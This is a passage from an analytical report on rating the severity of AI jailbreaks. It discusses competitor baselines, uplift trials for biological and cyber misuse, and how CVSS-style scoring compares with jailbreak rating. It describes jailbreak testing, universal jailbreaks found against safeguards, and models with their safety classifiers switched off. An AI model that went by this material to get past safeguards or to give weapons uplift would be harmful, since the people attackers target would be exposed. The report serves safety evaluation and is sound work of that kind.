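Developers sometimes know or suspect that a competitor is preparing a stronger model. Anthropic's 2025 clause covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, which could bring such a model into the comparison before anyone outside the rival company could use it. An unreleased model makes little sense as a baseline for severity, because attackers can't use it unless they steal it or work for the company, and a flaw does its damage in the months before the rival's release. Giving a flaw a low score because open-weight models will probably catch up is the same mistake.

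Unreleased versions of a model help measure what a jailbreak could yield. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it let outside testers use a variant with no biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Such a variant shows roughly the most a perfect jailbreak could extract. But attackers don't have access to it, and using it as the baseline would make almost any flaw look harmless.

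The testing also showed how quickly a model's safeguards can change before release. With its classifiers turned off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A competitor that saw only the early variant would have badly misjudged the product OpenAI later sold.

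Outside testers are better placed than competitors to make these comparisons. An organisation with access to unprotected versions of several companies' models could measure each model's capability and safeguards separately. Those measurements would cover most of what OpenAI's policy requires the company to confirm before relaxing any safeguards.

### When several companies share a flaw

The peer baseline has its most serious problem when rival models are equally vulnerable. In a variant of the running example, three companies' models share a flaw, and each gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. The attacker's chance is still 30% with the open-weight model and 10% without AI.

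| Companies that have repaired the flaw | Attacker's success | Effect of the latest repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | – |
| One | 50% | 0 points |
| Two | 50% | 0 points |
| All three | 30% | 20 points |

Each company can show that its own flaw adds nothing to the attacker's success, yet fixing all three flaws lowers that success by 20 points. The earlier example with a single bypassed rival had a similar gap between separate and joint fixes, but there one company's fix still helped on its own.

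Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses this kind of case. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong, even if it makes no difference by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He counted only the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example, that group is the three companies. A fourth company whose jailbroken model gives only 28% isn't part of the group, because attackers would do slightly better with the open-weight model.

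Williams and colleagues offer a legal parallel. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that protecting the worker at that mine would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable. The parallel isn't exact, since the worker breathed dust in every mine, whereas an attacker may use only one of the three models. But it shows that a defence based on what others were doing can fail in court even when its facts are true.

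The companies could reasonably reply that Parfit's gunmen lose nothing by not firing, while a company that repairs its model alone may block thousands of honest requests and prevent no attacks. Parfit also rejected the idea that people should claim an equal share of what a group achieves. In one of his cases, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could go elsewhere and save ten others single-handedly. If the fifth joins the four to claim a share of the hundred, the ten die. By the same reasoning, giving each company a third of the 20 points would be a poor way to decide what its engineers should do next.

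What the engineers should do depends largely on what the other two companies are likely to do. If each of them has an independent chance q of repairing the flaw, the expected benefit of the third company's repair is

q² × 20 percentage points

This comes to 16.2 points if q is 90%, 5 points if it is 50%, and 0.2 points if it is 10%. A company that expects its rivals to act responsibly should therefore rate its own flaw almost as severely as if its rivals did not share it. The excuse is strongest for a company that expects its rivals to do nothing. It is weaker if the company can influence them, for example by telling them about the flaw or by offering to fix its own model at the same time as they fix theirs.

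A severity report could give both the zero for a repair by one company and the 20 points for a repair by all three. A reader who saw only the zero would close the case, but the 20 points are a reason to call the other two companies.

### A race to the bottom

If every company judges itself by its rivals, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues warn that this can happen suddenly, as well as through the slow accumulation of small increases described earlier. One company could abandon its safeguards, and the others could quickly follow to avoid losing business.

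OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is only a weak safeguard against this. Suppose a developer's model costs at least $14,200 to jailbreak and an equally capable rival's costs $300. The developer could let the cost of jailbreaking its model fall to $301, a drop of about 98%, and still be more protective. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise is more demanding, but it relies on the estimates that are hard to make.

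Recent evidence gives some reason to hope that developers won't weaken their safeguards just because competitors' are weak. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year building layered safeguards, while competitors sold models whose safeguards FAR.AI could bypass for a few hundred dollars. Both companies had given themselves written permission to relax their safeguards, but neither seems to have used it much in the areas FAR.AI tested. They may have judged that those rivals' models were less capable, or may have worried about lawsuits, regulators and customers' trust.

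Strong safeguards at some developers did not lead all the others to improve, either. FAR.AI's tester found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. Competition alone does not seem to reliably strengthen or weaken safeguards.

### Using peers to set a floor

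FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, asks developers to withstand a set of easily accessible attacks, using defences that other frontier developers have already described publicly and put into their products. It treats a rival's stronger safeguards as evidence that better ones are feasible, whereas OpenAI's clause can allow a rival's weakness to justify lighter safeguards. Under the Minimal Standard, a developer therefore can't excuse its own failure by pointing to a rival that also failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 both fell short of the standard in July 2026.

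Under a standard built from existing defences, three companies that share a weakness all fail if a fourth has already fixed it, even if repairing any one of their models would achieve little alone. A government could make the standard a condition for selling to public agencies, as FAR.AI suggests, which would give the three a reason to act at about the same time. But if no company has yet found a defence, the standard has nothing to require. Developers would then have to decide whether to withdraw the feature or the model based on the total risk rather than on a comparison with competitors.

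FAR.AI calls this a minimum. Timm and colleagues write that meeting it does not make a model secure, since it leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. It also doesn't measure the burden on honest users, which was the best argument for the peer baseline. The leaderboard's test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place.

Other tests could measure how often safeguards block harmless requests. GovAI recommends that developers report this rate alongside how easily people can bypass the safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including under attack. If one company blocks an attack while still answering nearly all harmless requests, its competitors can hardly claim that the same fix would block too many of their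 customers' harmless requests.

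## What uplift studies can and cannot measure

The success rates in the running example, from 10% without AI to 50% with the flawed model, are invented. Researchers estimate real rates with uplift studies, in which one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another group attempts it without. The main published trials compare using a model with using the internet alone. A trial that compared the model with another good model would usually need far more people.

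### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial run in a real laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help novices with five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless.

One uplift trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Its results measure uplift for people with about that much skill, not for the experienced staff of a state weapons programme.

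An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use language models and 76 to a control group that could not. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which did not use random assignment, follows one novice who used an AI hacking tool on challenges from a past competition, and compares the result with those of 29 people who had entered it. The novice may have had more time or talent than the competitors, so the difference in their results doesn't measure how much the tool helped.

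The baseline in an uplift study is set by the tools the control group can use. In the laboratory trial, both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The model group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI answers that search engines display. Four of the 76 control participants later admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. This was a no-AI baseline, or probably as close to one as a trial can get. If the control group had been allowed to use an open-weight model, the trial would have measured uplift over that model instead.

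Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The researchers committed in advance to a primary endpoint (the result that would count most), which was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. This prevents researchers from trying many measures and reporting the one that looks best.

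Graders should not know which participants had the model, because knowing could bias their judgement. Two coordinators therefore collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before grading. The participants knew which group they were in, because a chatbot has no placebo equivalent.

The last step is to calculate the effect size, using the subtraction from the first section. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which corresponds to a range from roughly 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better.

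The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered endpoint.

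The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the blind grading made it hard for anyone to bias the results.

### The other main trials

Two studies from 2024 established the usual design, which compares people who have only the internet with people who also have a language model. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half of each group, chosen at random, also had GPT-4. It raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play terrorists planning a biological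 attack. Experts scored the plans, and access to a model made no significant difference. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

Anthropic's 2025 trial had more practical consequences. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

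Anthropic measured an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but so close that Anthropic could not rule out the danger. It released the model with the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes this as a precaution. Anthropic was judging its own product and chose the less commercially favorable reading of a borderline result, which makes it less likely that commercial interest drove the decision.

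The upper threshold, a fivefold improvement, could not be reached from a baseline of 25%, because it would require a score of 125%. Anthropic also offers a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means a gain of 80 points, it was impossible too. The lower threshold of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only 7 points above what the Opus 4 group achieved. Anthropic gives both the control and Opus 4 averages as plus or minus 13 points. Even if that describes the spread between individuals, which is the most favourable reading, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6, so a group of nine people is too small to show whether it was above or below 2.8.

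The control group also doesn't quite match Anthropic's stated baseline. In the same document, the company says it measures success against "tools available in 2023", which could include GPT-4, since it was on sale that year. The control group had only basic internet resources, so the trial may overstate uplift over the stated baseline.

Few developers were running uplift trials in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers published that month, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It presumably leaves out older models, since OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study in 2024.

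*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied work that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten novices without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one longer task each, either with or without the models. In the control condition, participants could search the internet but had to avoid language models, including the AI summaries in Google's results.

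The researchers' headline figure is that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate. This is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure and is larger here than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is 12 percentage points higher and about three and a half times its original level. On a practical virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI.

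In a larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon tested its own unreleased model by asking 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had a traditional search engine, a second had the model, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

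The researchers counted uplift as material only if at least one measure of plan quality rose significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then added training and content filters, and the researchers report that the model passed when they retested it.

The revision test probably overstates what the model added. The third group had an extra day to work on its plans, and no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

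The newest cyber trial involved people who already had relevant skills. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorized attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They paired participants mainly by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could use ordinary hacking tools but no language model. Each participant had eight hours.

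People with the model averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they found, against 27 for people without it, and they outscored the person they were paired with in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found at least one weakness inside the internal network, which wasn't directly reachable from outside, compared with three of the 20 without it. But the highest score came from someone without AI.

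| Trial | Participants | Control group's tools | Result without and with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Basic internet resources | Plan scores of 25% and 63% (Opus 4) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, with AI blocked | 6.6% and 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet, with AI forbidden | Accuracy of about 5% and 17% |
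| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Traditional search engine | Material uplift for one weapon type of four |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people in a penetration test | Hacking tools, with AI forbidden | 15% and 65% got findings in the internal network |

All five studies use a no-AI baseline, or something close to it, so none shows what a model adds for someone who already has a different model.

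### Why nearer baselines need larger studies

Suppose researchers want to compare two success rates, p₀ under the baseline and p₁ with the flaw. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that the study detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For the attacker in the running example, who succeeds 50% of the time with the flawed model, the formula gives these numbers:

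| Baseline | Success without the flaw | Difference to detect | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-AI | 10% | 40 points | 17 |
| Open-weight | 30% | 20 points | 91 |
| Peer | 45% | 5 points | about 1,560 |

Most of the increase in the number of people needed comes from dividing by the square of the difference in success rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Going from 40 points to 5 divides the difference by eight, which multiplies the number by 64. The rest of the increase comes from success rates near 50% being the noisiest to measure.

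A participant who attended every session of the laboratory trial spent 156 hours there. Two groups of 1,560 would need nearly half a million hours, about 20 times as many as that trial used. A cyber study designed like Yu and colleagues' would take only eight hours per person, but the researchers would have to find 3,120 people with some experience of penetration testing.

Their result also shows why the choice of baseline matters for rating a jailbreak. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is probably an open-weight model, like other recent DeepSeek models, and the researchers picked it partly because it seldom refuses this kind of work. If it is open-weight, the rise from 15% to 65% is the gap between the no-AI and open-weight baselines for that task. Suppose a jailbroken frontier model would get 75% of people into the internal network. That is 60 percentage points above the no-AI baseline, which a trial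 with 20 people per group would almost certainly detect, but only 10 points above the open-weight baseline, which would take about 330 people per group to detect.

Researchers can reduce these numbers somewhat by matching participants in pairs, having each person work under both conditions, setting several tasks per person, or using a graded score instead of success or failure. If people's graded scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, about 110 people per group are enough to detect a 5-point difference in the average. But a 5-point rise in a plan's score doesn't mean the attack is 5 points more likely to work. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical mistake, so the average score could rise from 25% to 63% without anyone producing a workable plan.

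### Rating a flaw instead of a model

Most of these trials ask how much a model could help an attacker if its safeguards were weak or absent. Rating a jailbreak requires a different set of groups, all of which have the internet:

| Group | Success in the running example |
| --- | --- |
| The model with the jailbreak applied | 50% |
| The same model with its safeguards working | 12% |
| The best substitute, here the bypassed rival | 45% |

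As before, the jailbreak adds 38 points over the safeguarded model but only 5 over the substitute. A trial comparing the jailbroken model only with the safeguarded one would make the jailbreak look very serious, and a trial comparing it only with the substitute would hide how badly the safeguards had failed.

The jailbroken group should use the actual jailbreak rather than an unrestricted internal version of the model. Testers should make the substitute model as capable as an attacker could make it. If attackers could combine the two models, a fourth group should have both.

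Zhang and colleagues' trial had no group that used the same models without safeguards, so it can't show how much better participants would have done without them. They report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But participants who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one, or may have received a vaguer answer without noticing.

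This design does have one advantage over the usual one, which is that participants need not know which model they are using. Because every group has a chatbot, researchers can give them all the same interface and apply the jailbreak behind the scenes, which also keeps participants from learning the technique. Refusals would still reveal which participants have the safeguarded model, but in the more important comparison, between the jailbroken model and the substitute, neither group would have to know which model it had.

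The peer comparison needs about 1,900 people per group if the researchers split their 5% error rate between the two comparisons, a common precaution. A developer could hardly justify giving that many people a jailbroken frontier model to plan attacks with, so the tasks would have to be harmless stand-ins.

### Plans, laboratories and real attacks

Measured uplift can differ greatly between stand-in tasks. The Anthropic trial and the laboratory trial both gave non-experts models of the Claude Opus 4 generation and compared them with a control group that had only the internet. In the Anthropic trial, the models more than doubled scores for written plans, but in the laboratory trial they made no detectable difference to how many people completed the core laboratory work.

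Some of the gap comes from the demands of hands-on work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells, while a chatbot mostly describes it. The models also often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a novice may not notice these errors. Anthropic itself calls written plans a much weaker proxy for actually doing the work.

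The laboratory trial was still easier than a real project in some respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one process. The trial understates the uplift from models if they are good at helping people obtain materials, but overstates it if most novices would fail at that step whatever help they had.

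Small choices in the task can also remove an effect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a long virology problem, both groups received the published paper that contained the method they needed. The group with models scored 53%, and the group without scored 58%. Much of a model's value may lie in finding the right paper, which the researchers had already done for everyone. This test is weak evidence, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused. Similarly, testers rating a jailbreak will underrate its severity if they give the control group a hint that attackers wouldn't have.

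An uplift study also measures only the people who take part. It can help estimate the chance of success in Anterola and colleagues' harm calculation, but not the number of attempts or the damage per success. Testing paid volunteers can't show how many more criminals would attempt a task if they had the jailbreak.

### Novices and experts

Most biological uplift trials recruit novices, because there are many of them and developers worry about giving them abilities that only specialists have had. But a flaw can matter more to someone who already has some skill. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' accuracy rose over three times as much as the students', although the difference could be due to chance. A specialist knows what to ask and is more likely to recognise a wrong answer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that expert users can have AI agents test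 and improve far more designs than they could alone. A trial that gives novices a chatbot and a basic task would not measure this advantage.

Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and start from a higher success rate. In the first section's hypothetical example, state hacking teams succeed 86% of the time with a rival's model and 87% with the flawed one. By the formula, detecting that difference would take about 18,000 teams in each group, which is surely more than exist. Estimates of such attackers' uplift over a peer baseline will have to come from expert judgement or from tests of particular steps in an attack.

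Novices also vary in how well they use models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although the models could have analyzed photographs of their cells. On most of Zhang and colleagues' tests with available data, the best model alone beat the novices using models. Training users better, or making the product more convenient, could therefore raise uplift without any change in the model. But the participants who used models most in the laboratory trial were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not help.

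### Results that arrive late

Hong and colleagues finished their trial on 22 August 2025 and published in February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so they did most of their work with older models. By publication, developers had released newer ones. The baseline had also changed. AISI put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025, so some of the help that the trial measured was probably becoming available to anyone with the hardware to run an open model.

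A developer that has just learned of a jailbreak can't wait for an uplift trial. In the Fable 5 case, the government issued its order about a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary. Even the eight-hour cyber study needed recruitment, matching and expert review of 128 findings.

Developers could test people in advance with the leading open-weight and rival models on a fixed set of tasks, and repeat this every few months. When a jailbreak appeared, they would only need to test a group using the jailbroken model. The comparison would lose some of the protection of random assignment, because the later participants might differ from the earlier ones, but getting an estimate within two weeks could be worth that loss.

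### Benchmarks as a cheaper stand-in

The usual shortcut is to leave out human participants and compare the models' scores, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. This makes large samples affordable. At the prices AISI reported for its simulated network attack, 1,560 runs each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 would cost about $200,000. If attackers would let an AI agent do nearly everything, this kind of test measures the threat fairly directly.

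Testing a model on its own can mislead if people would stay involved in real misuse. Yu and colleagues also let their AI agent attack the network without human help. It scored 76 points, more than the average person using the same model, but it found nothing in the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people who worked with it found something there. This was a single run, so the agent might have done better on another attempt. Still, someone who saw only that run would have concluded that the model didn't help people get past the outer defences, when it seems to have made them about four times as likely to do so.

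Benchmarks can also err in the other direction. Language models were already beating experts on written virology tests when the laboratory trial found no significant gain in completed work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk have quickly saturated, meaning models score close to the maximum. If a jailbroken model and its substitute both score 95%, the test will show no uplift, even if one is much better at guiding a novice through a week of work.

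Benchmarks are therefore most useful for narrowing down how much uplift a flaw provides. If an open-weight model fails nearly every task that the jailbroken model completes, the flaw probably adds a lot of uplift, and a developer shouldn't wait for a human trial before acting. If the scores are close, the uplift could be small, or the benchmark may not measure what matters to users.

### When a study finds no difference

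A study can fail to find uplift because there is none or because the study couldn't have detected it. Hong and colleagues planned their sample assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. By their later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A doubling would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

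Tasks can also be too easy. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. If nearly everyone succeeds without the model, the model can't raise the success rate much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular molecule. Pilots like these are useful for finding tasks of the right difficulty, but they are too small to show whether a model helps.

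The rule for declaring uplift also affects how reassuring a negative result is. Gupta and colleagues required a significant gain in both new and revised plans, which reduces false positives but makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

Low statistical power matters most under the peer baseline, where a developer usually hopes to find no difference. With 20 people per group, a study has only about a 6% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50%, and about a 26% chance of detecting one from 30% to 50%. A developer could run a small study in good faith, report no significant uplift, and call the flaw minor, even though the study would probably have missed an increase of either size.

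A developer that wants to call a flaw minor should have to show that the confidence interval excludes any uplift large enough to matter. If people's true chance of success is 45% with either model, a study needs about 1,200 people per group to show with 80% power that the flaw adds less than 5 percentage points. With 20 per group, the interval would extend about 30 points on either side of the estimate, and the developer would have to report that it doesn't know whether the flaw is minor.

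## What software severity scores compare a flaw with

A developer that can't wait for an uplift trial needs a faster way to rate a jailbreak. Software companies rate vulnerabilities with CVSS, which quickly turns a checklist of technical properties into a score from 0 to 10. Anthropic explicitly modelled its jailbreak scale on CVSS, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out. But CVSS uses none of the three baselines, and its makers never meant it to measure what a vulnerability adds to attackers' other options.

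### From a checklist to a number

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS. The current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), has three groups of metrics that affect the score.

The base group describes the vulnerability itself and should stay constant over time and across users. Five of its eleven metrics concern how hard an attack is: where the attacker must be, which defences they must evade, what other conditions must hold, what privileges they need, and whether another person must do something, such as open a file. The other six rate the damage as loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, separately for the vulnerable system and for any other systems the attack affects.

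The threat group has one metric, which records whether attackers have used the vulnerability, somebody has only published a demonstration, or neither. The environmental group lets an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances, for example if a firewall protects the system or the system holds nothing important.

The vendor usually supplies the base metrics, and its customers are supposed to add the rest. If they don't, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability and the affected system is critical.

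These metrics allow about 15 million combinations. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how volunteers turned them into scores. They sorted the metrics into five clusters with 3, 2, 5, 3 and 3 levels of severity, which gives 270 sets of similar combinations. Experts then repeatedly judged which of two sets was worse, and an algorithm that is also used to rank chess players from their match results ordered the sets based on those judgments. Five committee members marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and FIRST averaged their answers. A lookup table gives each set a score, and a small adjustment separates the combinations within each set.

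A CVSS score is therefore a summary of expert opinion about technical properties. It doesn't estimate deaths, dollars or the chance of an attack.

### A worked example

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026, starts with a vulnerability that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a network device without a password or a user's help. It then adds protections one at a time.

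| What the organisation knows | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond the vendor's base metrics | 9.3 (critical) |
| A firewall limits attacks to neighbouring networks | 8.7 |
| Attackers must also evade an intrusion prevention system | 7.7 |
| The system is also available only some of the time | 7.7 |
| Only administrators can reach it | 7.3 |
| A public demonstration exists, but no known attacks | 6.4 (medium) |

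Limited availability doesn't lower the score because its metric is in the same cluster as the metric for evading defences. That cluster has only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system had already moved the vulnerability to the lower one.

Every adjustment concerns either the device's surroundings or the tools for attacking this vulnerability. If the device had a second vulnerability that gave attackers the same control, none of the scores in the table would change.

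### What counts as a gain

CVSS does make one comparison, which FIRST's *User Guide* for the previous version described as being between the attacker's privileges before and after exploitation. Under the specification, analysts rating damage should count "only an increase in access, privileges gained, or other negative outcome". If an attacker needs permission to read files before using the vulnerability, and gains permission to change them, only the permission to change them counts.

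The counterfactual is thus the same attacker facing the same system without the vulnerability. The closest equivalent for a jailbreak is the same model with its safeguards working. In the running example, that means comparing the 50% success rate with 12% rather than with any of the three baselines.

Even this comparison isn't a true subtraction. Where access has increased, FIRST tells analysts to score the final level:

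damage = level after the attack, if it is higher than before; otherwise none

A flaw that gives an attacker access to all restricted data gets the top rating for confidentiality, even if the attacker could already see some of it. A jailbreak scored this way would be rated on the whole 50%, although it added only 38 percentage points.

The FIRST user guide does consider other vulnerabilities when an attacker uses several in one attack. If one vulnerability lets a stranger run code on a computer and another lets a local user take over the computer, an analyst can rate the two together, using the easier way in and the worse damage. A second vulnerability can therefore raise the rating if an attacker can combine it with the first, but the rating doesn't fall if the second makes the first unnecessary.

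This makes sense for somebody maintaining a server. Suppose the server has two holes, each of which gives attackers full control and scores 9.3. Repairing only one still leaves attackers with full control, so each hole has zero uplift while the other is open. The owner needs to repair both, and CVSS keeps both scores at 9.3 until that is done.

### Severity and risk

FIRST says that base scores measure severity and that people should not use them alone to assess risk. It says a score that includes the threat and environmental metrics comes "much closer" to doing so. NIST, the US standards agency, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The CVSS specification leaves out the number of customers affected, financial losses and threats to life or property, though an organisation can record a danger to human safety in the environmental metrics.

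Many organisations use base scores to set priorities anyway. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticised this in a December 2018 report, *Towards Improving CVSS*. According to IBM's summary, they argued that people misuse CVSS as a risk score and that its output can be unreliable for deciding what to fix first. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues brought the debate to the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2021 with *Time to Change the CVSS?*

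One of them, Art Manion, had helped develop CVSS. In his slides *Desperately Seeking Severity*, Manion (2017) described the goal as information for better risk decisions, while CVSS offered the "proximate severity and impact of a vulnerability". He doesn't put all the blame on the people who maintain CVSS. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he calls their documentation very clear and objects to the emphasis on base scores.

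Critics also objected to version 3's formula, which assigned numbers to labels such as "low" and "high" and did arithmetic with them as if the distances between the labels were known. NIST (2022) tested whether the equation matched its maintainers' expert opinion, because critics had called some of its features unintuitive and unjustified. Version 4's rankings by direct comparison are a reasonable answer to the objection to the formula. They don't prevent misuse of the scores, since even a perfect ranking of severity wouldn't show which vulnerabilities attackers will use.

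A security professional replying in the mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019) blamed the misuse on a failure of basic vulnerability management rather than on CVSS. That is fair to FIRST, but a base score assumes by default that attackers have a working exploit, and according to the FIRST implementation guide, only 3% to 5% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. An organisation that rushes to fix everything scored above 9 will therefore spend much of its time on vulnerabilities that nobody is attacking.

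### Predicting attacks and choosing a response

Two later tools address the questions that CVSS leaves open. One, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a catalogued vulnerability in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS uses more than 1,400 features, and that its third version can cover the same risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

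EPSS reflects substitutes indirectly, because attackers who have an easier way in may ignore a vulnerability, which lowers its chance of exploitation. But EPSS doesn't measure what a repair would achieve. Suppose a vulnerability has a 40% chance of exploitation, and nine in ten of the attackers who would use it could easily switch to another. Repairing it would lower the chance of a successful attack by only about 4 percentage points, but its EPSS score would be 40%.

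Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which also came out of Carnegie Mellon, replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version that Cert-IST's *SSVC* describes, the user answers questions about four things:

1. whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability
2. how readily attacks can spread
3. how much technical damage they do
4. how they affect the organisation's mission and people's well-being

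The answers determine the response. "Track" means monitoring the vulnerability internally, "attend" means warning others to prepare, and "act" means asking them to fix it immediately. The SSVC guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets priorities by how an attack would affect the particular organisation, so two organisations can reasonably respond differently to the same vulnerability.

Cert-IST sees no conflict between CVSS, a method for scoring, and SSVC, a method for deciding. Carnegie Mellon's vulnerability centre, CERT/CC, has shown that they can work together. Its *CVSS v4* rebuilds the CVSS severity ratings as a decision table for use with SSVC, without the numerical scores.

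| Tool | What it produces | Effect of attackers' other options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | None |
| EPSS | A probability of exploitation | Indirect, through what attackers choose to use |
| SSVC | A recommended response | None, unless the tree includes a question about them |

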